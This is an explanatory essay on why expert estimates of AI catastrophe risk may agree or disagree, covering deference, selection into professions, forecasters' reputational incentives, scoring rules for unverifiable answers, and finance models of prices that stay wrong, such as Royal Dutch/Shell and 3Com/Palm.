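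In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a researcher who writes as Tsvi describes his own deference to Yudkowsky. In 2016 he used to explain his work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, by saying how it would help people understand advanced AI. He now thinks he should have said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, although his original explanation was also true. He thinks deference led the whole group to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI.

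Tsvi sees the same problem in current forecasts. Most of the money and effort spent on reducing AI risk is based on the assumption that AGI is less than ten years away, and he thinks this consensus is both overconfident and partly illusory. Some of the people who repeat it have no argument of their own, so a critic has nobody in particular to answer. Tsvi asks these people only to admit that they are deferring, not to stop. If ten people say they expect AGI soon because Alice does, a listener knows he has heard one opinion and can examine Alice's reasons. The sequel, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), adds that deference can make an open question look settled.

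Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's strategy, wasn't satisfied with this. He had pointed out at the time what he saw as the group's mistakes, and he thought that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied the main strategic questions first. Tsvi answered that each of those questions could take a career to study. Both may be right. Specialists have to take most things on trust, but if none of them has examined the shared strategy, their agreement adds no evidence for it beyond the judgement of the person who proposed it.

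These accounts make deference plausible but don't show how common it is. Garfinkel and Tsvi describe the part of the field they know best, and people can be wrong about why they came to believe something. Answers to the AI Impacts surveys vary widely, whereas they would be close together if all AI researchers had followed the same leader. Deference could still be strong inside smaller groups, where it would create agreement within each group and help keep the groups disagreeing with each other.

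A survey could measure deference by asking experts for both their own impression of the risk and their all-things-considered belief, which also takes other people's views into account. If the impressions ranged from 1% to 40% and the all-things-considered beliefs only from 5% to 25%, the difference would be due to deference. The survey could also ask respondents who had influenced them most. If half of them gave the same three names, their answers would amount to far fewer independent opinions than there were people in that half.

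### Why slower communication can help

If deference makes people abandon promising ideas too soon, a group might do better when its members hear less from one another. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found this in computer models of scientists who choose between an established method and a new one. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better and learns from the results of connected colleagues. Groups whose members saw all of one another's results settled on an answer faster, but groups with fewer connections settled on the right answer more often.

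In an invented example, a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Three teams try the new method ten times each, and give it up if they see it succeed in fewer than half of the trials. If the teams pool their 30 trials, there is about a 10% chance that bad luck makes all of them quit, and then nobody collects the results that would show their mistake. If each team sees only its own ten trials, it has a 17% chance of quitting, but the chance that all three quit is only about 0.5%. A team that continues can later show the others that the method works.

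Without pooling, though, a group spends more time on bad ideas. If the new method worked only 40% of the time, the chance that anyone was still using it after those trials would be about 18% with pooling and 75% without. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that slower communication helps mainly on hard problems, where the methods are nearly equal and the group is small or has little data.

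Zollman's result applies when people's beliefs determine what evidence they collect, so it covers choosing a research programme but not stating a p(doom). If everyone in AI safety moves to the favoured approach, nobody learns whether the neglected one would have worked. Zollman also found that strong initial convictions can keep people working on rival approaches as well as poor communication can, though a group with both may never settle on the better approach. Experts who start as far apart as the two sides of the 2023 debate may already have all the variety they need, and hearing less from one another could only prolong their disagreement.

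## How selection and incentives shape what experts say

Experts can form lasting camps even if they never defer to anyone. People choose a profession partly because of what they already believe, so members of two professions may disagree from the day they join. Pay, reputation and attention can then give experts reasons to state probabilities that differ from what they believe.

### Why professions start out with different views

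People who think AI could kill everyone have a reason to study that danger, and people who expect it to cure diseases have a reason to build it. Suppose 1,000 students hold one of three views about the risk of catastrophe, and a fifth of them go on to work in AI (the numbers are invented):

| Estimate of the risk | All students | Become safety researchers | Become AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
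| 2% | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| 10% | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| 40% | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Average estimate | 12% | 29% | 6% |

The two professions end up 23 percentage points apart, although nobody has changed their mind. Each profession also looks more united than the students were. Two thirds of the safety researchers say 40% and about 70% of the developers say 2%, so a newcomer to either group could easily mistake the effect of selection for a consensus based on evidence.

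*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, argues that selection would skew expert opinion towards a field's premises even if every expert were perfectly rational and shared the same prior. This requires only three conditions: people have seen different evidence, they enter the field where they expect to learn the most of value, and a field looks more valuable to those who accept its premises. The essay's example is philosophy of religion, where 70% of specialists accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. Studying the arguments may have converted some specialists, but believers also have more reason to choose the subject.

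One reader objected that perfectly rational people who know each other to be rational would reach agreement by talking, as Aumann's theorem implies. The essay's author replied that they would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. Another reader thought the argument worked badly for physics, where good evidence eventually produces agreement. That exception doesn't help much with AI catastrophe, because such evidence may not arrive in time.

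Selection also affects the quality of the arguments outsiders hear. The essayist doesn't believe in homeopathy but expects that a homeopath would sound better informed in a debate because the homeopath has spent far longer on the subject. Similarly, people who take AI risk seriously have written most of the detailed work about it, so the amount of that work is poor evidence that they are right, and no evidence that they are wrong. The 200 students at 40% may have been the ones who had seen the best evidence.

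AI companies differ in the kind of person they attract. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to International Business Times, he said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. If he is right, a student worried about AI might join one company as a developer and avoid another. To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to survey students before they chose a career and again some years later.

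### Copying others to protect a reputation

Once experts have a job, they may say what is safe for their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who ignore good private information and copy one another because they care about their reputations. A manager in this model may copy an earlier choice even when he thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right, whereas people in an information cascade copy because they think the earlier choices are probably right.

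The model has two managers, Ana and Ben, who decide in turn whether to invest in similar projects. Half of all managers are smart and half are ordinary, and neither Ana nor Ben knows which kind they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a smart manager's information about the projects is right 80% of the time and an ordinary manager's is right 50% of the time. Good and bad projects are equally common. Smart managers all see the same information, so they make the same mistakes.

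Ana decides first and follows her information. Ben sees her choice and then makes his own. Later everyone learns how the projects turned out, and employers work out how likely Ben is to be smart. If they assume that each manager's choice reflected his or her own information, they reach these figures:

| | Ben right | Ben wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana right | 65% | 13% |
| Ana wrong | 53% | 46% |

Ben's reputation barely suffers if he and Ana are both wrong, since smart managers make the same mistakes, but it is badly damaged if he is wrong alone.

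Now suppose that Ana invests and Ben's information indicates that the project is bad. The two pieces of information cancel, leaving a 50% chance that the project is good. If Ben contradicts Ana, only one of them will be right, and he can expect employers to put his chance of being smart at 33% on average. If he copies her, he can expect them to put it at about 56%. He therefore invests, so his choice doesn't reveal his information to anyone else.

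Employers who understand this will learn nothing from Ben's choice, because he would have copied Ana either way. Their estimate will stay at the initial 50%, which is still better for him than 33%.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required smart managers to make the same mistakes. If Ana's and Ben's information were independent, employers would judge Ben only on whether he was right, and with even odds he would have no reason to copy her. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this result depends on good and bad projects being equally common, so herding can occur under much less special conditions. If 60% of projects are good, Ana's and Ben's conflicting information cancels out, and Ben still sees a 60% chance that the project is good. Investing then gives him the better chance of looking smart, so he copies Ana even though their information is independent.

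### Why some forecasters exaggerate

Other forecasters gain by standing out. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled economists who have the same information and whose employers also value publicity. The forecaster who turns out to be right gets the publicity, but shares it with anyone who made the same forecast.

Suppose 100 economists agree that there is a 60% chance of moderate growth, a 30% chance of fast growth and a 10% chance of slow growth, and that those who forecast correctly share a prize of publicity equally. If all of them forecast moderate growth, each can expect 0.6% of the prize (60% divided by 100). The first to switch to slow growth would have a 10% chance of winning all of it. Economists who cared only about publicity would therefore spread out until 60 forecast moderate growth, 30 fast and 10 slow, when each could expect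 1%. Readers would see deep disagreement among economists who all believed the same thing.

Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 forecasts of American growth from 1976 to 1995. Industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to attract clients, differed by 0.82 points. Yet standing out made forecasts worse, since the consensus was more accurate over the period than all but one of the 38 firms with a long record. Mitchell and Pearce found a similar pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel. Their results were consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than forecasters at financial institutions.

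Forecasters may also become bolder as their careers advance. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) found that older and more established economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), his data covered 118 economists, whose growth forecasts moved 0.22 points further from the consensus with every ten years of experience. Those who stayed with one employer changed little, but the 11 who founded firms under their own names became much bolder. Lamont attributes this to good predictions helping a reputation more than bad ones hurt it.

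Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's analysis on another survey, and the results contradicted Lamont's. That survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast, so its members have no publicity to gain. This may explain the difference, though the surveys could differ in other ways too.

Forecasters may also make bold forecasts sincerely, because they are overconfident and give their own analysis too much weight. The published numbers would look much the same whether or not the forecasters believed them.

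### When stated opinions narrow and when they widen

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, put caution and exaggeration into one model. An honest forecaster reports a weighted average of what everybody already expected and what her own evidence suggests:

forecast = *w* × own evidence + (1 − *w*) × general expectation

Here *w* is τ / (τ + ν), where τ is the precision of her evidence and ν is the precision of the general expectation. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so more reliable information gets more weight.

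Suppose everyone expects AI systems to score 40 on a new test next year. Ana has private evidence that points to 80 and is exactly as reliable as the general expectation, so her honest forecast is 60. If she wants to look well informed, she wants readers to think her evidence was close to the eventual result. Her best guess of that result is 60, so she wants them to think her evidence pointed to 60. Someone with that evidence would honestly forecast 50, so Ana says 50 if her readers take forecasts at face value. Her forecast then gives her evidence a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2. In general, if an honest forecast would give her evidence a weight of *w*, this one gives it *w*².

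In a contest with a prize for the closest forecast, she moves the other way. Most of her rivals will be nearer to 40, so she will share the prize with fewer people if the result is high. When everyone reasons like this, the weight on private evidence rises to

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

With equal precisions, the three motives give these results:

| What Ana wants | Weight on her evidence | Her forecast | Spread across forecasters, compared with honest forecasts |
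|---|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 50% | 60 | The same |
| To look well informed | 25% | 50 | Half |
| To win a contest | 62% | 65 | 1.24 times as large |

The last column describes forecasters with equally good but different evidence. The spread of forecasts in a survey could therefore halve because careers had come to depend more on appearing to have sound judgment, even though the forecasters' beliefs were as far apart as before. That would meet the definition of convergence, but only in what experts say.

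If readers realise that forecasters are shading their answers, shading stops working, and forecasters become vague rather than honest. In one version of the model, they report only whether they expect a high or a low result. An AI expert who calls the risk "serious" but declines to give a number may be doing the same, or she may have no number in mind.

Caution is more likely when forecasters don't know how good they are and their audience judges each of them on soundness. Exaggeration is more likely when there is a prize for being the best, or when forecasters are confident in their ability and want to show it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which financial forecasters who depart from the general expectation tend to go too far, which fits the contest model better. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, examines forecasters who have motives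 for both caution and exaggeration. These motives work against each other, so a forecaster with the right mixture could end up saying roughly what she believes.

All these models assume that everyone will see the result. Nobody will be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so experts' incentives depend on how people react to the estimate itself. Laster and colleagues describe a simpler incentive that still applies, the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the desktop card index. Journalists who want a range of views call people known for extreme ones, whether or not those people have ever been right.

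### Money, status and attention in AI

AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, which gives them a financial reason to think well of the technology. Economists have looked for this kind of bias in other forecasts, with mixed results. Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Laster and colleagues looked for a similar lean in growth forecasts, but the type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. They note that this was a weak test, because their categories didn't separate firms by how much they gain from growth.

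For AI, it isn't even clear whether companies benefit from playing risk up or down. Talk of extinction may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also suggests to investors that the technology will be extraordinarily powerful. Some critics therefore dismiss the companies' warnings as marketing. If the critics are right, executives should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon reports the opposite. He says executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and that he has heard the same people express fear privately. If so, they are understating their concern, much as Ana does when she says 50 but believes 60.

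Coxon's account is one man's report of private conversations, but two people who still work at Anthropic supported parts of it. Hubinger confirmed that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so if shares made people complacent, senior staff should be less concerned. But the pattern, if it is real, fits several explanations, since senior staff also gain most if warnings attract investors, and Anthropic may promote people who share its founders' concerns.

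Sceptics have interests too. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers need, and a slowdown would hurt its sales. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. That interest can't explain why he came to believe that these models won't reach human-level intelligence, because he was already saying so at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. His low estimate of extinction risk, however, suited Meta. An interest is a reason to check someone's arguments more carefully, but it doesn't prove that they are false.

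Staff at safety organisations have an incentive not to report very low risk figures, because their donors think the danger is worth reducing and an organisation that concluded the risk was negligible would have little reason to exist. Yudkowsky has complained of pressure in the other direction. He thinks researchers around Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety work, once settled on AGI in about 2050 and a 5% risk because those figures sounded moderate and kept them welcome among their peers. Others in the same discussion warned of hindsight bias, since a forecast that looks foolish today may have been a reasonable answer to a hard question. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show whether the figures were an honest mistake or a socially convenient one. Still, the two pressures would push safety researchers towards the middle, away from both 0% and 99%.

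Experts mostly get attention for views far from the consensus. In an article for Project Syndicate, Philip Tetlock writes that some hope the media will weed out pundits with poor records, while sceptics fear that more famous pundits are less accurate. An expert who says "almost certainly" or "zero" is easier to quote than one who says 7%. Exaggerating for attention would also distort average estimates. In Laster and colleagues' model, the average forecast stays accurate because high and low exaggerations cancel. But an expert who wants to stand out from a 5% consensus can go only 5 points lower and up to 95 points higher, so exaggeration would raise the mean well above the median. The AI Impacts surveys show such a gap, but sincere high estimates would also produce it, and respondents to those surveys have no publicity to gain.

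### Do people in industry forecast differently?

If interests strongly distorted forecasts, people in industry should answer differently from academics and policy specialists. The first results from LEAP showed no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Karger and Kuusela's economic survey also showed only small differences between groups.

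Superforecasters are a useful comparison because most of them have no career in AI to protect. In late 2025 the panel forecast the total capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 92 gigawatts for experts and 86 for superforecasters, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups gave similar answers on most questions, and when they differed, experts usually expected more progress. This could be because experts are enthusiastic about their field or because they know it better.

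These results count against a large bias in forecasts of AI progress. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, on which experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight in the 2022 tournament. People become AI safety researchers because of their views on extinction rather than on data-centre capacity, so selection should most affect answers about extinction. LEAP also quotes its panellists' reasoning without naming them, so they avoid some of the pressure that an executive faces in an interview. A direct test would be to ask the same people for their estimates twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names.

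### Speaking against one's interest

People tend to believe a statement more when the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company. They were probably not trying to promote their former employers.

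Their actions are good evidence that they sincerely hold their beliefs, but people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs as well as true ones. Leaving can also bring rewards. Kokotajlo went on to co-write *AI 2027*, which made him one of the best-known forecasters in the field. Hinton was 75 and already famous when he left, so he had little to lose by being bold, like the established economists in Lamont's data.

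Resignations also don't show how common a view is. If only 1% of a company's 5,000 employees were terrified, 50 people might resign in alarm, and the news would cover each resignation but not the 4,950 people who stayed. Resignations can even make a company's staff look less worried. If five of the ten most worried developers in the invented example resigned, the developers' average estimate would fall from 6.4% to 5.2% without anyone changing their mind.

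The 2026 employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* has similar limits as evidence. Employees who own shares appear to benefit from rapid growth, so their public call for restraint deserves some weight. But signing a letter is usually a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and some people may have signed only because others had, as in an information cascade. The letter also shows only that its signatories accept the same text, which someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% might both do.

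### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Forecasters who will be scored against the result have a reason to be honest. For questions without a timely result, researchers have tried scoring people against one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad, Mellers and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer, with a larger penalty the further the prediction is from that median. If forecasters believe that the other group is skilled, well informed and trying hard, their best guess of the truth should also be their best guess of that group's median.

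In one experiment, researchers used questions whose answers could be checked, and people rewarded by this method were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. That exercise couldn't test accuracy, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't choose.

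Reciprocal scoring fails when Ana knows something the other group doesn't. Suppose she has discovered a danger that raises her estimate from 5% to 20%, and she expects the others, who haven't heard of it, to say 5%. She then gets the best score by saying 5% too. Similarly, if she knows the others are superforecasters whose median was 0.38% last time, the method rewards her for repeating that figure. Two groups that both aim at a famous published figure could agree perfectly without examining any evidence. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, so its participants had a reason to study one another's views as well as the risk.

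Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, avoids rewarding the most popular answer. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log (actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares)

People also lose points for inaccurate predictions of the shares. Suppose a survey asks whether the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%, and 40% of respondents say yes. Those who say yes predict that 35% will, and those who say no predict 20%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 25% for "yes" and 74% for "no". With natural logarithms, "yes" scores log (40/25), or about 0.47, and "no" scores log (60/74), or about −0.20. Although "yes" is the minority answer, it scores higher because it is more common than respondents predicted.

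This encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. So Ana, who would say yes, expects more people to say yes than Ben does. She also expects people like Ben to underestimate that number, so she thinks "yes" will be surprisingly common. Ben expects the same of "no". In Prelec's model, each of them gets the best expected score by telling the truth, provided the others do too.

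The best-known test is *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012), which surveyed about 2,000 psychologists about their own misconduct. The researchers told some of them that honest answers, as scored by Prelec's method, would increase a donation to charity. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Nobody knows the true figure, but few people would falsely confess to fraud, so the higher number is probably closer to it.

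Prelec's proof assumes a large group with a common prior, which experts on AI risk may not share. Suppose Ben is a sceptic who thinks that only 10% of his colleagues privately agree with him, but that everyone else, having watched sceptics on television, will predict 30%. He expects his honest answer to be rarer than his colleagues predict, so he expects to score better by giving the other one. The scoring also works only if respondents understand it or trust the researchers who explain it, and a group that agreed in advance on what to say could defeat it. Even when it works, it reveals only what people believe, so an expert who has misread the evidence will still report the wrong number.

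## How finance explains prices that stay wrong

Financial markets reward accuracy without a special scoring rule. A trader who knows that a share is too cheap can buy it and profit when the price recovers. The efficient market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama developed in the 1960s, holds that competition for such profits keeps asset prices in line with all available information. Yet some prices have stayed demonstrably wrong for years, and since the 1970s economists have worked out several reasons why informed traders may be unable or unwilling to correct them.

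### How trading should correct a price

Suppose a share sells for $80 when the available information supports a value of $100. Informed traders buy it, which pushes the price up until it reaches $100 and there is no more profit to make. If the share sells for $120, they sell it. Those who don't own it can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it for $120 and later buying another to return to the lender. If the price has fallen to $100 by then, they keep $20, less the fee for borrowing.

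In the purest case, known as arbitrage, a trader buys and sells the same asset at the same moment for two different prices. *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) explains that arbitrage can correct prices even if not everyone is rational, as long as the people who recognise the error control enough money. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues) describes the usual argument for a slower correction, in which people who trade on mistaken beliefs buy high, sell low and eventually lose so much that they leave the market.

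Both kinds of correction can fail because arbitrage in practice is expensive and risky. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) lists four obstacles: the risk of the trade, the cost of selling short, limits on borrowing, and a shortage of capital.

### When pessimists can't sell

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller considered a market in which investors disagree and nobody can sell short. *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity* (2021) sets out his argument with investors who can each hold only one share. Suppose 100 of them value a share at amounts spread evenly between $50 and $150, and only 20 shares exist. The 20 most optimistic investors buy them, and the price settles at about $130, the valuation of the least optimistic buyer. The average valuation is only $100, but the other 80 investors can't push the price down towards it because they can't sell short.

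For valuations spread evenly around an average, the price is

price = average + half the range × (1 − 2 × shares / investors)

which here is 100 + 50 × 0.6. If the valuations ran only from $75 to $125, the price would fall to $115, although the average would still be $100. More disagreement therefore means a higher price, provided there are fewer shares than half the number of investors. With 70 shares, the price would be $80, and more disagreement would lower it.

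If each investor could also sell one share short, the price would fall from $130 to about $90. Sixty investors would buy and 40 would sell short, so the 60 shares bought would equal the 20 existing shares plus the 40 sold short.

Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, give a version in which investors dislike risk and can buy as many shares as they want. Their valuations are spread evenly up to κ above and below an average of μ. If they all agreed, they would pay μ − *R*, where *R* is the discount they need for bearing the risk. Without short selling, the price is

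μ − *R* if κ is less than *R*, and μ + κ − 2√(κ*R*) otherwise

With an average valuation of $100 and a discount of $10, this gives:

| Range of valuations | Price | Investors who own the share |
|---|---|---|
| $95 to $105 | $90 | All |
| $60 to $140 | $100 | Half |
| $10 to $190 | $130 | A third |

Mild disagreement has no effect, because even the pessimists want to own a few shares at that price. Stronger disagreement drives them out of the market, so a share with few owners may be overpriced. CFA Institute's *Breadth of Ownership and Stock Returns* (2003) describes a test of Miller's theory based on the number of owners. The theory predicts that when fewer investors own a share than before, its later return will be lower.

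### Buying in order to resell

In Miller's market, at least the buyers think the share is worth its price. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, show that the price can be higher than anyone thinks the share is worth. They argue that the efficient market hypothesis implicitly assumes that rational people with the same information reach the same probabilities, which is the common prior of Aumann's theorem. The investors in their model have the same information but disagree about what it implies. These investors are indifferent to risk, have as much money as they need and can't sell short.

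A buyer in this market can always sell again next period, so the price is whatever the most optimistic group *a* expects from the next dividend *d* and the next price, multiplied by a discount factor δ for the delay:

*p*ₜ = max over *a* of *E*ₐ[δ(*d*ₜ₊₁ + *p*ₜ₊₁)]

In Harrison and Kreps's example, a share pays a dividend of $1 or nothing each period, and the discount factor δ is 0.75. Group A thinks the chance of a dividend is 1/2 after a period without one and 1/3 after a period with one. Group B thinks dividends come in runs, and puts these chances at 1/3 and 3/4.

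| Last period | Worth to A if held forever | Worth to B if held forever | Market price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dividend | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 | A |
| Dividend | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 | B |

(The article prints the last price as 2.04, but its own fraction, 27/13, comes to 2.08.)

Group B values the share more highly in both situations, at $1.45 after a period without a dividend and $1.91 after a dividend. If those were the prices, someone in group A could buy the share at $1.45, wait for the next dividend, and sell to B for $1.91. Group A expects this plan to be worth $1.75, so its members bid the lower price up to at least that. Group B can then pay more after a dividend, because it can later resell to A at the raised price. Each increase raises the other price until they reach $1.85 and $2.08, 27% and 9% above the highest value anyone puts on the dividends.

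The model makes strong assumptions. The investors disagree about how likely each future situation is, yet they all know exactly what the price would be in it. Harrison and Kreps call this a "heroic assumption". Each group is also certain of its own figures, as Ana and Ben were about their coin, so no record of dividends can make their forecasts agree.

Scheinkman and Xiong describe a model that replaces this certainty with overconfidence. Two groups see the same news, but each trusts a different part of it too much. New information keeps changing which group is more optimistic, so they trade shares constantly while the price is high. Something similar happened in the boom of the late 1990s, when internet companies made up 6% of the value of the American stock market but 20% of the trading.

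### When the error may grow

Even traders who can sell short may be afraid to bet against a wrong price. The economist Fischer Black wrote in *Noise* (1986) that noise makes markets somewhat inefficient but often stops people from taking advantage of the inefficiency. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues modeled a similar idea in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990). In their model, noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs that change unpredictably. Informed traders know that the price is wrong, but they have to sell in the next period, when the noise traders may be even more mistaken.

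The model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, so they ought to have the same price, which is 1. Noise traders affect the price of only one of them, and it sells for

*p*ₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ\*) / (1 + *r*) + μρ\* / *r* − 2γμ²σ² / (*r*(1 + *r*)²)

Here μ is the share of traders who are noise traders, and ρₜ is how much they currently overestimate the next price. ρₜ has mean ρ\* and variance σ². The dividend and the interest rate are both *r*, and γ measures how much all traders dislike risk. The second term is the effect of the noise traders' current mood, the third is the effect of their usual optimism, and the last is a discount for the risk that their mood will change.

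Suppose half the traders are noise traders, who are right on average but typically misjudge the next price by 0.2. With an interest rate of 5% and 2γ equal to 1, the average price is about 0.82. The asset sells for 18% less than its twin, although its dividend is just as safe and nobody is biased on average. An informed trader can see that the asset is cheap, but its price typically moves by about 0.1 either way, so she might have to sell at a loss.

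This result depends on the need to sell soon, because someone who could hold the asset forever would simply collect the dividends. De Long and colleagues also found that noise traders can earn more on average than informed traders, because they bear more of the risk they create. Scheinkman and Xiong discuss a separate model in which moderately optimistic traders with false beliefs survive in the long run for a similar reason. Losses may therefore drive mistaken traders out of the market less reliably than the usual argument assumes.

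### Other people's money

Most people who know enough to correct a price are professionals who invest for clients. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) showed that these investors may have the least money to invest when the price is furthest from the asset's true value.

Their model has three dates and one unit of an asset, so its price equals the total amount that people spend on it. The asset is worth *V*. Fund managers know this, but their clients don't, and the market learns it only at date 3. Until then, pessimistic noise traders spend too little, by *S*₁ at date 1 and, if they become more pessimistic, by a larger amount *S*₂ at date 2. The managers start with funds of *F*₁ and invest *D*₁ of them at date 1. If the pessimism deepens, they invest everything they have left, *F*₂, at date 2. The prices are

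*p*₁ = *V* − *S*₁ + *D*₁

*p*₂ = *V* − *S*₂ + *F*₂

The clients don't understand the trade, so they judge the managers by their past returns:

*F*₂ = *F*₁ − *aD*₁(1 − *p*₂ / *p*₁)

If *a* is 1, clients leave their money alone and the fund shrinks by the amount it lost. If *a* is more than 1, they also withdraw money after a loss.

In Shleifer and Vishny's example, *V* is 1, *S*₁ is 0.3, *S*₂ is 0.4, *F*₁ is 0.2 and *a* is 1.2. If the managers invest everything at once, the first price is 0.9. When the noise traders become more pessimistic, the price falls to 0.764 and the managers have only 0.164 left. Holding the asset until date 3 would now earn 31%, compared with 11% at date 1, but the managers have 18% less money and must sell part of their holding. The second price depends on how the clients react:

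| Clients' reaction to the loss | Managers' funds at date 2 | Price at date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all of it (*a* = 0) | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Do nothing (*a* = 1) | 0.171 | 0.771 |
| Withdraw a little (*a* = 1.2) | 0.164 | 0.764 |
| Withdraw a lot (*a* = 2) | 0.120 | 0.720 |

The clients can't tell whether a manager was unlucky or incompetent, so they aren't necessarily foolish. Managers also act on the fear of a loss before it happens, keeping some money in reserve if they think the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%. At a 50% chance, the first price is 0.874 instead of 0.9.

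Some funds don't let clients withdraw quickly, and investors with fresh money could in principle buy when others have to sell. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that new investors help much in a crisis, since outsiders usually lack the knowledge and the reputation to raise money for an unfamiliar market. Gromb and Vayanos report evidence that forced sales move prices. Shares that mutual funds sold heavily because clients were withdrawing money fell by 7.9% relative to what standard models predict, then recovered 6.1% over the next year and 9.7% over 18 months. A fall caused by bad news about the companies would have given no reason to expect a recovery.

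### Waiting for others to sell

Shleifer and Vishny's managers want to correct the price but run out of money. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier described informed traders who have the money but prefer to wait. In their model, the price of an overpriced asset keeps rising faster than money in the bank would grow. Informed traders discover the error one after another, and none of them knows how many others have discovered it. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold, or when the bubble reaches its maximum age.

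No single trader can bring the price down, so each wants to sell just before the others do. She should sell once

chance of a collapse in the next period × size of the fall ≥ growth above the interest rate

Suppose an overpriced asset earns 2% a month more than cash but would lose 20% in a collapse. A trader who knows it is overpriced should keep it until the chance of a collapse in the coming month reaches about 10%. Every informed trader may therefore know the price is wrong and still own the asset.

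The error isn't common knowledge among these traders, so a public event that gives them all the same moment to sell can bring the price down, even if it contains almost no information about the asset. The model predicts that a bubble can last a long time in a market full of well-funded experts and then end suddenly.

### Twin shares

A price is normally hard to prove wrong because nobody knows the true value. Royal Dutch and Shell were an exception. Under a 1907 merger agreement, they ran a single business, with 60% of its cash going to owners of Royal Dutch shares and 40% to owners of Shell shares. Whatever the business was worth, Royal Dutch should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell.

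Lamont and Thaler report that Royal Dutch was 30% too cheap by this standard in 1981 and more than 15% too expensive in 1996. It remained more than 10% too expensive for most of the 1990s. Both shares traded in large, open markets, and selling them short was easy. Royal Dutch may have been overpriced partly because it belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large companies that many American funds have to copy. When the index's owner announced in July 2002 that it would remove Royal Dutch, the overpricing fell from 6% to 1%.

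Anyone could have bought the cheaper share and sold the more expensive one short, but there was no date by which the gap had to close. Suppose a fund buys $100 of Shell and sells $110 of Royal Dutch short, and the gap then widens from 10% to 15%. The fund has lost $5, which is half its capital if it put up only $10 and borrowed the rest. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, had $2.3 billion in this trade when the gap widened in 1998. It was also losing money elsewhere, and most of its bets were on bonds and derivatives. The wider gap made the trade more attractive, but the fund could not find new investors and eventually had to sell its positions. Shleifer and Vishny had published their model in 1997.

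Another American case did have an end date. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of Palm, its maker of handheld computers, and promised to give its own shareholders the rest later that year, about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. At the end of the first day, a Palm share cost $95 and a 3Com share cost $82, about $63 less than the Palm shares that came with it. At those prices, the rest of 3Com, a profitable business, was worth minus $22 billion. According to Gromb and Vayanos, the mispricing lasted about two months.

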